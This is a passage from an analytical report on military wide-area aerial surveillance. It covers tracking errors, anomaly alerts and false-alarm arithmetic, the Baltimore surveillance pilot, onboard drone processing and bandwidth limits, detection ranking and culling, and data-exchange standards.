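| One-way roads, clear view | 54 | 112 | 27 | 54 |

Using more frames removed between 72 and 81 percent of the identity switches. Even so, the better tracker made at least one switch for every two vehicles in about a minute or less of footage. At the rate in the two clear-view sequences, a ten-minute drive would contain six or seven switches, though this is a crude extrapolation because the errors probably cluster in dense traffic and many vehicles may have none. In the sequence with bridges and trees, the tracker also lost 16 of the 139 vehicles almost entirely.

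The method got its better results by working after the fact, when it could use later frames to settle earlier matches. Processing each sequence took five to twelve minutes on a laptop. Someone reconstructing an attack can wait that long, but a live system has to commit to a match within seconds. Faster computers would shorten the processing, but a live system still couldn't use frames the camera hasn't taken yet.

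The usual summary score almost hides these errors. Multiple object tracking accuracy, or MOTA, is

MOTA = 1 − (missed positions + false positions + identity switches) ÷ true positions

The better tracker scored between 96 and 98 percent on this measure. If a track switches to the wrong car and stays on it for the rest of the recording, the error lowers the score no more than missing a car in one frame. *VLA-ReID* (2026), a paper on tracking objects that look very similar, notes that detection errors often dominate the score.

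Another measure, IDF1, reflects how consistently each track stays with one vehicle. *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), a survey, gives the formula:

IDF1 = IDTP ÷ (IDTP + ½ IDFN + ½ IDFP)

IDTP is the number of positions with the right identity, IDFN is the number of true positions that lack it, and IDFP is the number of reported positions with a wrong identity. If the software detects two cars perfectly for 60 frames but swaps their identities halfway through, there are 120 true positions and two switches, so MOTA is 98 percent. Each track matches the same car for only half the time, so IDF1 is 50 percent. An analyst who wants to know where a car went needs IDF1, which Elliethy and Sharma did not report.

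Their results are nine years old, and trackers for ordinary video have improved since, but they still confuse objects that look alike. *GateMOT* (2026) describes a tracker that achieved an IDF1 of 79.0 percent on athletes in similar uniforms but only 64.5 percent on crowded bees. It made 1,058 identity switches in the bee footage, the fewest of any tracker in the comparison. City traffic in wide-area imagery also appears as a crowd of small, nearly identical objects.

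Tracks break even with better cameras. Near Nashville, fixed cameras cover 4.2 miles of interstate highway, and software turns the video into vehicle tracks with 25 positions a second. *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (2023) reports that these tracks break when an overpass or a taller vehicle hides a car, or when the tracking software fails. This made the data unsuitable for studying where journeys began and ended. Intelligence analysts often want that information from a track, and a circling aircraft has a much worse view than the Nashville cameras.

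### When the detector fails for a moment

In 2020, Sun and colleagues tested how well a tracker follows a vehicle when its detector misses the vehicle in a few frames. They combined Zhou and Maskell's neural-network detector with a Kalman filter, which followed one vehicle at a time from a starting point they set by hand. They then used a testing tool, DeepConcolic, to find small image distortions that made the networks miss the vehicle, and applied these to between one and four consecutive frames in tracks of up to 30 frames.

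Some tracks rejoined their original path, while others drifted away. The effect on a track could depend on which frames were disturbed. Disturbing one track's fifth and sixth frames threw it further off than disturbing its eleventh and twelfth. More interference didn't always cause a larger error. In one case, distorting two frames threw the track further off than distorting those two and the next.

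This probably happens because the gate widens while the vehicle is missing, and the filter accepts the nearest detection inside it. Whether it picks up a different car depends on the traffic passing at that moment. Sun and colleagues' main conclusion was that testing the detector alone would not predict the outcome. They illustrated this with example tracks but gave no overall failure rate.

An enemy who tampered with the images before the software processed them could hide a car from the detector and make its track drift, though such tampering may be difficult in practice. Ordinary gaps can probably cause similar drift, because the filter receives only a list of detections, and a car hidden by a tree or a shadow leaves the same gap in that list as one hidden by sabotage.

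### From a track to an alert

For the simplest alerts, someone draws a restricted zone on a map, and the software raises an alert when a track enters it. A watchbox does the same for a place of interest, such as a suspected weapons store. Other rules use speed and heading, and might flag any vehicle driving towards a camp's gate that would reach it in less than two minutes. An officer can read such a rule and understand why it produced an alert.

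Tracking errors affect these rules, because the software calculates speed and heading from successive positions. A person walks about 1.4 metres a second. If each detection is off by a metre, two positions one second apart show almost nothing about the person's direction, and the software may need to average over ten seconds or more. An identity switch can also give a harmless car another vehicle's history, including a visit to a watched house.

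Rules only catch behaviour that somebody thought of in advance. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance*, the white paper with the camp scenario, therefore adds a model of normal movement, which armed forces call a *pattern of life*. In a simple version, software records tracks for several weeks and works out how fast vehicles usually travel on each road, where they turn and at what hours. It then scores each new track by how rare similar movement was in the recordings, and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold.

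Suppose 2,000 vehicles pass a farm lane at night during the recording period, and 20 of them, or 1 percent, turn into it. If the software flags any movement made by fewer than 2 percent of vehicles, it will flag these turns, including those of the farmer driving home.

### Who decides what is normal

The farmer's trip is unusual only compared with the other traffic. A vet on an emergency call, a family fleeing shelling and a driver avoiding a pothole may all stand out more than an attacker who drives the same route every morning. If the attacker's trips were in the recordings the model learned from, it has learned that route as normal.

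Several people define "normal", most of them before the flight. Camp staff draw the zones, engineers choose which features of a track to measure and which weeks to record, and somebody sets the threshold. A model built from a quiet month will flag much of the traffic during a harvest or a religious festival. Fragmented tracks can also distort the model by making many journeys appear to start or end at a bridge.

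These choices may still be reasonable. A base commander might accept nightly alerts about a farmer in exchange for early warning of a truck bomb. But the software measures how rare a movement is. Whether the movement is hostile depends on facts that a track doesn't contain, such as who is in the vehicle and why they are there.

### Many movers, few targets

The rarity of real targets also means that most alerts can be false, even when the software makes few mistakes. In a hypothetical area with 10,000 moving people and vehicles, 10 are of real interest. If the software flags 90 percent of those 10 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, it produces 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones.

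real targets flagged = 10 × 0.90 = 9

others flagged = 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 100

The analyst receives about 109 alerts, and roughly one in twelve is correct. Checking them at two minutes each takes more than three and a half hours. For half of the alerts to be correct, the software could wrongly flag only about one in 1,100 of the other movers.

Adding a second condition can make the alerts far more manageable. If requiring a vehicle to head for the camp removes 90 of the 100 false alerts and three of the nine correct ones, the analyst has 16 alerts left, six of them correct. But the software has now missed four of the ten real targets, and the analyst cannot tell from the screen that it missed them.

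Broken tracks cause more false alerts. If the tracker splits every journey into three pieces and the software tests each piece separately at the same 1 percent false-alert rate, it produces about 300 false alerts instead of 100.

### The camp scenario again

In a scenario published in January 2025, Anneken and colleagues show how designers hope to manage such alerts. Two security perimeters surround the camp. The software flags the group to the east and the vehicle to the south because they have entered the outer perimeter. Their tracks are coloured to stand out against a grey map. A bar chart for each alert shows which features contributed most: the number of objects, their speed and their direction.

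Such a chart can help the officer spot a mistake, like a speed that no person on foot could reach. For the group to the east, though, the features are accurate and the suspicion is still wrong. Several people are moving towards the camp, but the wide-area image can't show that they are children playing. The software's guesses about their behaviour include digging, which near a military camp might mean a bomb.

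By this point the software has put the guards on standby. It then advises the officer that the group is too far away to judge, and the officer turns a close-up camera on each event. Based on the new images, the software recommends asking the local police to escort the children out of the perimeter. It also recognises weapons on the truck and, because the truck is now heading for the camp, recommends stronger measures. A specialist wrote the rules behind these recommendations in advance, based on the camp's standard procedures and the mission's rules on using force. The officer can ignore the recommendations, act sooner or wait for more information.

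This is a design study with mock-up screens, not an experiment. The designers chose the events and the correct answers, so the scenario provides no evidence about how often a real system would confuse children with attackers, or how a tired officer would respond. The scenario also has only two alerts and two available cameras. With the 109 alerts in the example above, most would have to wait for a camera, and the officer might have to judge a group like this one from a few pixels and a bar chart.

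### What tracks established in Baltimore

Baltimore provides better evidence of what tracks can establish in practice. From May to October 2020, Persistent Surveillance Systems flew camera planes over the city for the police that took one image a second. The Policing Project (2020), a group at New York University's law school, audited the programme's effects on civil rights. Each pixel covered a square about 37 centimetres wide (1.45 square feet), so a car covered 15 to 20 pixels and a person covered one to a few.

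Software stitched the images together, and analysts tracked people and vehicles by hand. An analyst found a person or car at a crime scene and followed it forwards and backwards in time. The company estimated that following someone through one hour of imagery took at least two hours. Analysts lost some people and vehicles in traffic or under cloud. The company could not start an investigation without a police request, so the pilot tested tracks and not automatic alerts.

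The analysts also judged for themselves what behaviour was unusual, noting when drivers swerved, ran red lights, or took side streets or indirect routes. One analyst recorded that a driver had gone to a university and added that "there are no classes going on currently". A person can weigh such details better than a simple anomaly model, but many innocent people visit a university outside term. The analysts could at least label a track "Determined Not Involved" or "Undetermined".

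A track alone could not identify anyone. It was mainly useful for showing when someone had passed a camera or licence-plate reader on the ground, so detectives did not have to search hours of video. One person or vehicle under investigation passed more than 70 city cameras. In another case, analysts followed a suspect past a shop's camera, and detectives used the footage and face-recognition software to identify the suspect, whom they then arrested.

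Ground cameras also let analysts find a car again after the planes had landed for the night. In one report, analysts followed a car on 17, 18 and 22 July and listed its stops at 11 places, although they had no aerial imagery from 19 to 21 July. On the last day, they noted that a woman was driving. Even a perfect track of a car does not show that the same person drove it throughout.

A preliminary evaluation by RAND (2021), a non-profit research organisation, found that the planes provided evidence for only 10 percent of the crimes that the programme was meant to help solve. This was partly because they flew only by day and the company never used more than two of the planned three. Among crimes still unsolved after a day, the solve rate was 7 percentage points higher for those with aerial evidence than for similar cases without it. RAND estimated that the programme may have helped solve 11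 additional serious crimes, but drew no conclusion about its overall effectiveness.

Baltimore did not renew the surveillance programme and deleted most of the data, according to Justia's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021). A federal appeals court later ruled that the surveillance had violated the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches, even though a person appeared only about a pixel wide in the images.

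## What the aircraft processes and what it sends down

The detectors and trackers described so far had access to every frame. On a military drone, the complete imagery usually exists only on the aircraft, because the radio link to the ground is hundreds of times too slow to carry it. Software on board has to shrink the imagery or select parts of it to send, and people on the ground work with only what they receive.

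### How far the imagery exceeds the link

ARGUS-IS, the camera array in the second version of Gorgon Stare, takes twelve images a second of 1.8 billion pixels each. If a pixel takes one byte, or eight bits, the data rate is

1.8 billion × 12 × 8 ≈ 173 billion bits a second

or 173 gigabits. The system's designers gave the speed of its radio link as 274 megabits a second in *A next-generation system enables persistent surveillance of wide areas*, an article they wrote before the system was finished. So the aircraft has to reduce the data by a factor of

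173,000 ÷ 274 ≈ 630

Without any reduction, sending one second of imagery would take ten and a half minutes.

The real gap is probably wider, because error correction uses part of the raw 274 megabits, and full-colour images take three bytes per pixel once the software has filled in the colours. STR, the Livermore magazine, reported that ARGUS-IS produces several terabytes a minute, whereas one byte per pixel gives only 1.3 terabytes.

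Ordinary compression leaves the imagery far too large for the link. According to STR, compressing still images makes them about ten times smaller, and standard video compression makes the data at most 30 times smaller. A 30-fold reduction would still leave 5.8 gigabits a second, 21 times what the link can carry.

### Ways to send less

The table compares several options for ARGUS-IS when it covers 40 square kilometres at 15 centimetres per pixel. The figures are rough calculations. They assume tenfold image compression, except where the table gives another method, and 8,000 moving vehicles, which is the capacity Livermore stated for Sonoma.

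| What the aircraft sends | Megabits a second | What the ground does not get |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel, uncompressed | 173,000 | Nothing is missing |
| Every pixel, with the best standard video compression | 5,800 | Some fine detail |
| The whole scene at 1.2 metres per pixel | 274 | People, and most detail in vehicles |
| 65 live windows | up to 274 | About 99 percent of the scene |
| Background and moving objects, coded separately | 173 | Anything the software mistakes for background |
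| A chip of each moving vehicle, once a second | 26 | People, parked vehicles and surroundings |
| Detections only, once a second | 6 | All imagery |

Lowering the resolution reduces detail equally across the whole city. At 1.2 metres per pixel, a car covers about six pixels and a person covers less than one. The aircraft could instead send one frame a second at about 34 centimetres per pixel, which is sharp enough for vehicles, but the tracker would make more mistakes at that frame rate. With either option, software on the ground can still search the entire area.

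The ARGUS-IS designers chose live windows as the main way to send imagery down. There are at least 65 windows, each showing 640 by 480 pixels at twelve frames a second. At full detail, each window covers 96 by 72 metres of ground, and together they cover about 1.1 percent of the scene. Before compression they need 1.9 gigabits a second, or three times that in full colour, so the aircraft has to compress them by a factor of between 7 and 21. It uses JPEG 2000, an image format that lets users vary the frame rate and the degree of compression. Users can also reduce the detail in a window to make it cover more ground.

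People on the ground choose where the windows go by marking places on a map or asking for a window that follows a certain vehicle, and the ground station passes the request to the aircraft. The aircraft's sixteen processing modules, each handling 23 of the 368 cameras, correct the brightness, join the images and cut out the requested views. All the pixels go through the first steps, but most are not processed further.

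To help analysts decide where to place a window, ARGUS-IS was also meant to send *image chips*, small cut-outs of the full image showing vehicle-sized moving objects anywhere in the scene. A chip 64 pixels across covers less than 10 metres of ground and needs very little data. An analyst can use it to check whether a detection is a car, but it doesn't show where the road leads or who is standing 20 metres away. The software makes no chips for parked cars or people on foot.

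Sending only detections saves the most bandwidth. A position, a time, a class and a score might fit in 100 bytes, so even 8,000 detections a second would use about 2 percent of the link. But an analyst who receives only "vehicle, 0.83" and a position can't tell a truck from a badly aligned roof without requesting an image.

ARGUS-IS first flew on a crewed Black Hawk helicopter, though its designers had planned for a drone. Shephard Media's *BAE Systems completes first flight of Persistent Surveillance System* reported that the tests demonstrated multiple video windows and the tracking of vehicles and soldiers on foot. It also said the onboard processor could track thousands of targets at once. That figure describes the processor's capacity and doesn't show how many of the tracks would be correct.

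### Sending the background once

Most of a city doesn't change from one second to the next, so sending images of every building twelve times a second wastes bandwidth. Persistics, the Livermore software that removes parallax by matching images pixel by pixel, uses this repetition to compress the imagery by a factor of about 1,000. That would reduce the data rate of ARGUS-IS to 173 megabits a second, well within the link's capacity.

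The software calibrates the cameras so that the mosaic can be treated as one image. It then combines many views of the same ground into a detailed background, and compresses the background and the moving objects separately.

Rough arithmetic suggests a saving of this size is plausible. Suppose the aircraft sends a complete background once a minute, plus a chip of each of 8,000 vehicles twelve times a second, all compressed tenfold. The background needs 24 megabits a second. The chips need 79 megabits a second if they are 32 pixels across, barely enough to hold a car, and 315 if they are 64 across. The total reduction is about 1,700-fold with the small chips and 500-fold with the large ones.

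Persistics needs the aircraft to keep circling the same area, because it builds a good background from repeated passes. It also needs a lot of computing power. In 2011, it ran on a cluster of twelve computers, each with seven graphics processors, that could do 40 trillion calculations a second. STR and AFCEA, a US association for military electronics, both reported that the 1,000-fold compression came from processing Constant Hawk footage on this kind of ground equipment. Compression on the ground saves storage but doesn't reduce the data sent over the radio link, since the footage has already come down. The Livermore team hoped to have the system in the air by 2013 and to send down "only the information that is pertinent to the end user".

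STR says the compression loses no "pertinent information", but the software selects what counts as pertinent before an analyst sees anything. It can safely drop sensor noise and flicker. It might also drop a person digging slowly at a roadside if it fails to detect them as a moving object. Averaging over many passes could then erase that person from the background, and the analyst would see a sharp picture of an empty road, with no blur to suggest that anything was missing.

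### What stays on the aircraft

Data missing from the link matters less if the aircraft keeps a full copy, because an investigator can go back to the original frames after it lands. At one byte per pixel, ARGUS-IS produces about 78 terabytes an hour, or more than 900 in a twelve-hour flight. Tenfold compression reduces that to about 93 terabytes. A modern set of drives can hold that much, but storing it was a serious problem when the system was built. Holger Jones, who led the Persistics project, told STR that until then there had been "no practical way to store that much data".

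JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, studied the problem in 2008. Its report, *Data Analysis Challenges*, found that the volumes of military sensor data were significant but manageable with existing and expected storage technology. The harder task was to give analysts the data they needed. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2009), JASON saw useful parallels in particle physics and astronomy, where researchers filter their data to reduce what they must store and process.

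How long an aircraft keeps its unselected imagery is mostly unknown. The public figures mentioned earlier range from six hours or more on Cardcounter's processor to 30 days for the first Gorgon Stare. SNC, Gorgon Stare's maker, offers search and rewind after a mission and says the new ground station's archive holds 85 percent more than the old one. SNC gives no retention period, and a ground archive may hold only what the aircraft sent or a crew copied after landing.

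### Agile Condor

Agile Condor is a US Air Force project to put a powerful computer in a pod under a drone's wing. Barnell and Raymond (2015) described the design in *Agile Condor*, an Air Force Research Laboratory presentation. A sealed, air-cooled case holds three processing units, each containing two small computers, each with a laptop-class graphics chip. According to the presentation, the six chips together could do about 6.6 trillion operations a second, close to the seven trillion that SRC, the developer, advertises in *High Performance Embedded Computing*. The pod was to use 400 to 500 watts.

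The laboratory ran flight tests in Utah in July 2015 with a larger setup, rated at 18 trillion operations a second and drawing 1,400 watts. The setup ran software that turns radar echoes into images, and the presentation includes a preliminary image with pixels half a metre apart. This is decent evidence that a computer of that size could process radar data in flight, but not that it could find a vehicle in the image.

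SRC delivered the first pod in 2016, and the Air Force had expected to fly it that year. In 2019 the Air Force hired the drone maker General Atomics to fit the pod to a Reaper. The defence news site TWZ could not establish whether the pod had flown before then. In September 2020, General Atomics' *GA-ASI Successfully Demonstrates High-Powered Computing at the Edge* (2020) reported that a Reaper had carried the pod from a test centre in North Dakota and that the software had worked with the aircraft's camera turret and radar.

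General Atomics said that the Reaper could now "identify objects autonomously", and that the pod proved the company could speed up the cycle from observation to action "accurately and effectively". It did not publish recall, precision or a count of objects. The flight showed that the parts worked together on a real aircraft, but the announcement doesn't show how well the software recognised objects.

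SRC promised much more in a 2018 white paper quoted by TWZ. The company described a "detect and notify" process in which the pod analyses everything the sensors collect and alerts people on the ground only to what matters. SRC argued that this was better than sending everything, which clogs the link, or storing it on the drone, which means waiting for the drone to return. It also listed future abilities, such as choosing which sensor to use next. Barnell and Raymond's slides went further, showing a drone that loses both its satellite navigation and its radio link, recognises targets by itself, avoids a threat and continues the mission.

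TWZ noted that the pod would discard "empty" imagery, which could mean deleting it or just not sending it. The difference matters because, if the drone keeps the recording, somebody can later check whether the frames really were empty.

TWZ also noted that a pod like this would be especially useful with Gorgon Stare, but the 2020 flight used the Reaper's ordinary sensors. Wide-area imagery would require much more processing. Seven trillion operations a second, divided among the 21.6 billion pixels ARGUS-IS produces each second, is about 320 operations per pixel. That is ample for background subtraction but too few to run a modern neural network over the whole scene.

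### Gorgon Stare's processor and tip and cue

Gorgon Stare already processes imagery on board, and its redesign includes a faster computer with its own storage. According to SNC, the new processor allows higher frame rates, sharper images and colour, all of which should make detection software more accurate. That is reasonable, since detectors do better with more pixels and more frames. SNC calls the computer "AI-ready", which means it can run detection software, but SNC doesn't name the software or give an error rate for it.

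The extra pixels also make it even harder to send the imagery to the ground. At just one frame a second and one byte per pixel, the sensor's 8.1 billion visible-light pixels produce 65 gigabits of data a second.

SNC uses a feature called tip and cue to choose where to look. It opens a live wide-area stream wherever another sensor, such as a radar, detects something. The stream can cover a fixed place or a moving object, and nobody has to read out coordinates or steer a camera. The new pod can also carry several tactical radios, so nearby troops can get the data directly.

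The Air Force's earlier Blue Devil programme had linked wide-area imagery with other sensors, according to Defense Media Network. The service also planned a large airship to carry several of these sensors, but cancelled it.

Tip and cue saves time, but it also means that the other sensor determines what people see. Anything the radar misses gets no stream unless an analyst is already looking there. Errors in the tip's position can also lead analysts to the wrong person. A high-definition stream at full detail covers about 450 by 250 metres. If a device that locates phones gave a position that was wrong by 300 metres, the person with the phone could be outside the picture, and the analyst might mistake someone inside it for that person. SNC's claim is about the speed of the cue, which doesn't affect the accuracy of the tip.

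### What became of Smart Sensor

The Pentagon's most ambitious attempt to move analysis onto the aircraft was Smart Sensor, a project of its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Janes reported that the centre had also supported the Agile Condor flight. In November 2020 the centre awarded General Atomics $93.3 million to work on a Reaper that could recognise objects, control its own sensors and direct its own flight, according to the company's *GA-ASI Awarded Smart Sensor Contract* (2020). Inside Defense explained that one purpose was to relieve overloaded data links by having the aircraft pick out the imagery worth sharing.

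The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory wrote the core software, which the project called the "Brain". The Air Force tested it for four weeks in April and May 2022 at a range in the western United States. This was its first independent test on a government-owned aircraft. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which had by then absorbed the centre, announced that the Brain could report its observations without the usual analysis on the ground (CDAO, 2022). Lieutenant General Michael Groen, the centre's former director, said the team had completed "most of their technical objectives" and that this was not yet an operational test. The announcement doesn't identify the objectives that the team missed.

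The project team made four rounds of visits to pilots, sensor operators and intelligence staff on the ground, according to a June 2022 poster by its programme manager, Joseph Geeseman, and colleagues. The visits involved 83 participants, assuming nobody took part twice. The team asked them which tasks they would hand to the software and which they wanted to keep. It also looked for screen designs that made the software's mistakes easier to notice.

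One of the poster's ideas was a "competency measure", which would adjust a detector's score for how much training the software had had on the task. A detector trained on desert roads might give a fishing boat a score of 0.9, and an analyst could better judge that score if the screen also showed that the detector had been trained on very few images of boats. But the designers' features for spotting errors can do little about an object the aircraft never reports, because nothing about it reaches the screen.

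In 2023 Smart Sensor was deployed for 90 days with US forces in the Indo-Pacific, where General Atomics says it was successfully demonstrated at sea. The company then won a second contract, worth $94.8 million and due to end on 31 March 2026 (*GA-ASI Awarded AI Smart Sensor Contract*, 2024), bringing the total for the two contracts to $188 million. That end date has passed without a public test report or an announcement that an armed service has adopted the system, so it is unclear whether Smart Sensor finished, continued under another name or lapsed. Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the digital office's "flagship capability teams" were Maven Smart System, which is software for people on the ground, and War Data Platform.

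### What flew in 2025 and 2026

Most of the publicly reported flights of onboard AI in these two years used it to fly the aircraft. NAVAIR (2025), the US Navy's aviation command, reports that the service tested Shield AI's Hivemind, a program that plans routes and carries out manoeuvres without remote control, on a jet-powered target drone. In July 2025 an experimental Air Force drone flew with government-owned autonomy software and exchanged data with other aircraft, according to General Atomics' *XQ-67A Demonstrates Autonomy and Datalink Interoperability During High Desert Flight Test* (2025). Neither flight tested software for choosing imagery.

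The MQ-9B, a relative of the Reaper, spent several months of 2026 testing a Saab radar that gives early warning of aircraft, according to Seapower Magazine's *GA-ASI and SAAB Perform Advanced AEW Flight Testing on Uncrewed MQ-9B* (2026). After heavy Reaper losses, the Air Force is looking for a cheaper aircraft to fly the same missions, according to Trevithick and Altman's *First Look At General Atomics' Wildfire, Its Successor To The MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). An onboard processor designed around the Reaper's payload and power supply may therefore have to fit a different aircraft.

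The closest recent match to the wide-area problem is a planned system described in a company announcement, sUAS News' *Sapient Perception Goes Stratospheric* (2026). A high-altitude craft would carry very-high-resolution cameras, and onboard software would find small objects and send down "intelligence" in place of raw imagery. The company expects to use it to spot ships that hide their position. The public record has no measured result from 2025 or 2026 for software that selects wide-area imagery in flight, though armed forces may have flown more than this in secret.

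### Ranking and culling

The software often produces more detections than the link, the close-up cameras or the analysts can handle. It can rank them, so that the most important go first, or *cull* them, dropping some before it reports them. Ranking often has the same effect as culling, because the detections at the bottom of a long list are never handled.

Tahmoush (2015) proposed a ranked list of this kind, called a priority queue, in *An automated analysis of wide area motion imagery for moving subject detection*. The software aligns consecutive frames and shows the differences between them in false colour, which makes moving objects easier for a person to see. It also queues detections for automatic inspection by a camera with a narrower view. A detection's place in the queue depends on its location and the probability that it is real. Operators set the priorities in advance, and the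 queue can change as new events or other information come in.

In a hypothetical example, an operator gives the approach road to a base three times the weight of anywhere else, and the software multiplies that weight by the probability that a detection there is real.

| Detection | Probability | Weight | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the approach road | 0.60 | 3 | 1.80 |
| Glint from a roof beside the approach road | 0.50 | 3 | 1.50 |
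| Truck on the highway | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Person on a farm track, burying a bomb | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |

If the close-up camera has time for two looks, it inspects the car and the glint. By design, the queue puts the person on the farm track last, because people are small and hard to detect, which lowers the probability, and because the operator didn't expect trouble there. Neither number measures how dangerous the person is.

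The camera may never reach the detections low in the queue. If each look takes 20 seconds, it can make 180 looks an hour. The detector that Zhou and Maskell ran on the full Wright-Patterson mosaic produced about 850 detections per frame. Looking at each of them once would take almost five hours, and most of the vehicles would be gone by then. Designers can raise a detection's priority the longer it waits, but this delays looks at detections that seem more urgent.

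Culling also makes the effective threshold depend on the traffic. Suppose the aircraft has a slow radio that carries 125 reports a second. It can report all 100 moving vehicles on a quiet night, but only the highest-scoring 1.6 percent of 8,000 at rush hour. A car that reached the analyst's screen at midnight could go unreported at eight in the morning with the same score. To interpret an empty patch of map, an analyst would need to know how many detections the aircraft dropped, and ideally where.

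### A measured example of culling

*MITE-Net* (Xu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for search-and-rescue drones and reports the effects of discarding more or less of the video. The system is meant to find swimmers in 4K video, which has about 8.3 million pixels per frame, using a small onboard computer. Shrinking the video makes swimmers disappear, and processing the video in full-resolution tiles is slow.

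Their system first detects small moving things with a simple filter modelled on the vision of insects such as dragonflies, applied to a shrunken copy of the motion signal to save power. It ranks the points it finds and keeps the best ones, normally 25. It then cuts a patch of 16 by 16 pixels around each point from the full-resolution frame, and a very small neural network classifies the patch. Each patch is like an image chip, except that it goes to another program on the same aircraft.

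By the paper's operation counts, MITE-Net needs about 70 operations per pixel, while YOLOv11n, a compact general-purpose detector, needs about 15,700. On paper, MITE-Net would fit within the roughly 320 operations that Agile Condor could perform on each ARGUS-IS pixel. MITE-Net used 3.2 watts for the detection itself and kept up with 30 frames a second.

MITE-Net worked well at sea. A swimmer counted as found if the software matched them in at least three of five consecutive frames at any point in the test video. MITE-Net found every swimmer even with N at 10, although an average frame shows about 11. It must have left at least one swimmer off the list in many frames, but it listed each one often enough to find them all. With N at 25, finding a swimmer took 69 frames on average, or a little over two seconds, and 299 frames in the worst case. Raising N from 10 to 25 and then to 50 added no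 swimmers and increased the false-alarm rate from 35 percent to 68 and then 83.

Shrinking the motion signal by a factor of four in each direction did not lower the success rate. At a factor of eight, the rate fell to 83 percent, equivalent to failing on two of twelve swimmers. The aircraft's designers might still choose a factor of eight because it uses less than half the power.

The same system failed on drone video of city streets with pedestrians, moving cars and parked cars. It found 8 percent of the targets at the normal setting and none at the power-saving one, and over 99 percent of its reports were false. Xu and colleagues attribute this to both stages. The motion filter worked poorly against the cluttered background, and the network was too small to sort out what the filter passed on. YOLOv8n-P2, a detector adapted for small objects, found 36 percent when run on the full-resolution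 video in tiles, but it processed only about five frames a second.

These were low-flying drones with one camera each, so the results don't show how well a military system would perform. But MITE-Net had a perfect score over water, and testing it only there would not have shown how it would perform over a town.

### How losses multiply

An object must pass every stage before a person can see it. The following rates are illustrative and don't describe any real system. Each is the share of relevant objects that pass a stage, out of those that passed the previous one.

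| Stage | Share that survives | Left of 100 relevant objects |
|---|---|---|
| The software detects the object | 0.9 | 90 |
| The tracker keeps it in a usable track | 0.8 | 72 |
| The aircraft sends it after ranking and culling | 0.7 | about 50 |
| The ground software puts it in front of an analyst | 0.9 | about 45 |

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.45

No single stage looks disastrous, yet fewer than half of the relevant objects become visible to a person. Improving the detector from 0.9 to 0.99 would raise the total to about 50. Improving the culling step from 0.7 to 0.9 would raise it to 58, so a faster link or a better queue could help more than a better neural network.

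Multiplying the rates is correct only because each one applies to the objects that passed the previous stage. Engineers usually test the stages separately, though, and the same object can fail several tests. A dark car in a shadow, for example, is hard to detect, hard to track and likely to get a low priority. If the four rates came from separate tests on the same 100 objects, the number that passed all four stages could be anywhere from 30, if no object failed more than one test, to 70, if the failures overlapped as much as possible. The four rates alone aren't enough to tell where in that range the real system lies.

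To find out how many vehicles and people reach an analyst, someone has to follow the same objects from the original imagery to the screen, and that requires imagery the software did not select. Particle physicists deal with a similar problem by recording a small random sample of collisions, whether or not their filters would keep them. A wide-area system could set aside one of its live windows for this. If the window moved to a random place every ten seconds, in an hour it would show up to 2.5 square kilometres of a 40-square-kilometre scene. People could mark every vehicle and person in that footage and count how many had reached an analyst.

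## How sensors, software and ground stations exchange detections

The parts of a system that carry data from the camera to the analyst's screen often come from different companies. In Gorgon Stare, a BAE Systems camera array sits in an SNC pod under a General Atomics aircraft, and the ground station feeds an Air Force network that also handles data from many other sensors. A detection is useful outside the pod only if the next program can tell which number is the latitude and which is the confidence score.

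A common format reduces the number of translators that makers have to write. Ten kinds of sensor and ten kinds of ground station would need 100 translators if makers wrote one for every pair, but only 20 if each product had one for the common format. The problem was growing quickly in 2011, when *Standards for Motion* (Buxbaum, 2011) reported that the number of sensors and platforms providing full-motion video had risen from a few dozen to thousands in ten years.

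Randall and Maenner (2013), in *Standards for efficient employment of wide-area motion imagery (WAMI) sensors*, warned that people might not be effective at choosing which small windows to download from a wide-area image. They described a format for detections and tracks that would help software open a window when something entered a watchbox or crossed a "trip wire", a line on the map. Two companion formats covered the commands that move the windows and the files that store the full recording.

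The Motion Imagery Standards Board (MISB), part of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), wrote these formats. NGA supplies maps and imagery analysis to the US armed forces and intelligence services. According to NGA's *Motion Imagery Standards Board (MISB)*, the board's standards apply to any motion-imagery system used by the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies, and they help officials decide whether to accept a company's product. A newer body has taken over the board's responsibilities and kept it as a focus group, according to NGA's *GEOINT Media Standards Board (GMSB)*.

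### From the pod to a patrol's map

When a wide-area pod detects a truck that a patrol a few kilometres away needs to see on a map, the pod's software first writes the detection in MISB ST 0903, a format for moving targets in video. ImpleoTV (2025), a company that sells software for such data, describes it as a structured way to report each target's location and attributes. Every item consists of a numeric key that identifies the field, the length of the value in bytes, and the value itself. The length lets a receiver skip any field it does not recognise, so old software can read new records but may ignore part of them without warning.

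The pod then places this record inside a larger one, ST 0601, which describes the aircraft and the camera, including where the centre of the image falls on the ground. The truck's position may be recorded only as an offset from that centre, so a program that separates the two records can lose the truck's location.

Both records travel with the video in a stream that follows STANAG 4609, the NATO standardisation agreement that sets the alliance's official format for exchanging motion imagery (Beaufays, Stanbridge and Smith, 2021, *OGC Testbed-16*). The stream synchronises the data with the pictures in the same way that television synchronises sound. The format applies to video of at least one frame a second, so most wide-area imagery qualifies.

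The ground station unpacks the stream, works out where the truck is, and links the detection to earlier ones if the pod has not already done so. It then sends a short message in a format called Cursor on Target, which gives an object's type, location and time. The patrol's map program draws a symbol at that location.

Engineers from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that developed Cursor on Target, demonstrated a similar chain in October 2008. An Outlaw drone sent video and its accompanying data to the ground, and the engineers' software turned the data into Cursor on Target messages for a Marine Corps map display and Google Earth, according to *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Exercise to Assess Common Data Link (CDL) Technology*.

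### Radar detections and tracks

Radar reports use another format, STANAG 4607. MITRE traces it to a US team that had to replace several moving-target formats with one. It covers both detections and requests from the ground to the radar, according to NATO (2005). Huckins notes in *Evolution of a Standard* that a sender can include very detailed data for targeting or less for general awareness. Two reports in the same format may therefore differ greatly in content. NATO (2013) uses "moving target" broadly, to include ships, low-flying objects and "stationary rotators", the last of which would cover a parked vehicle with a spinning antenna.

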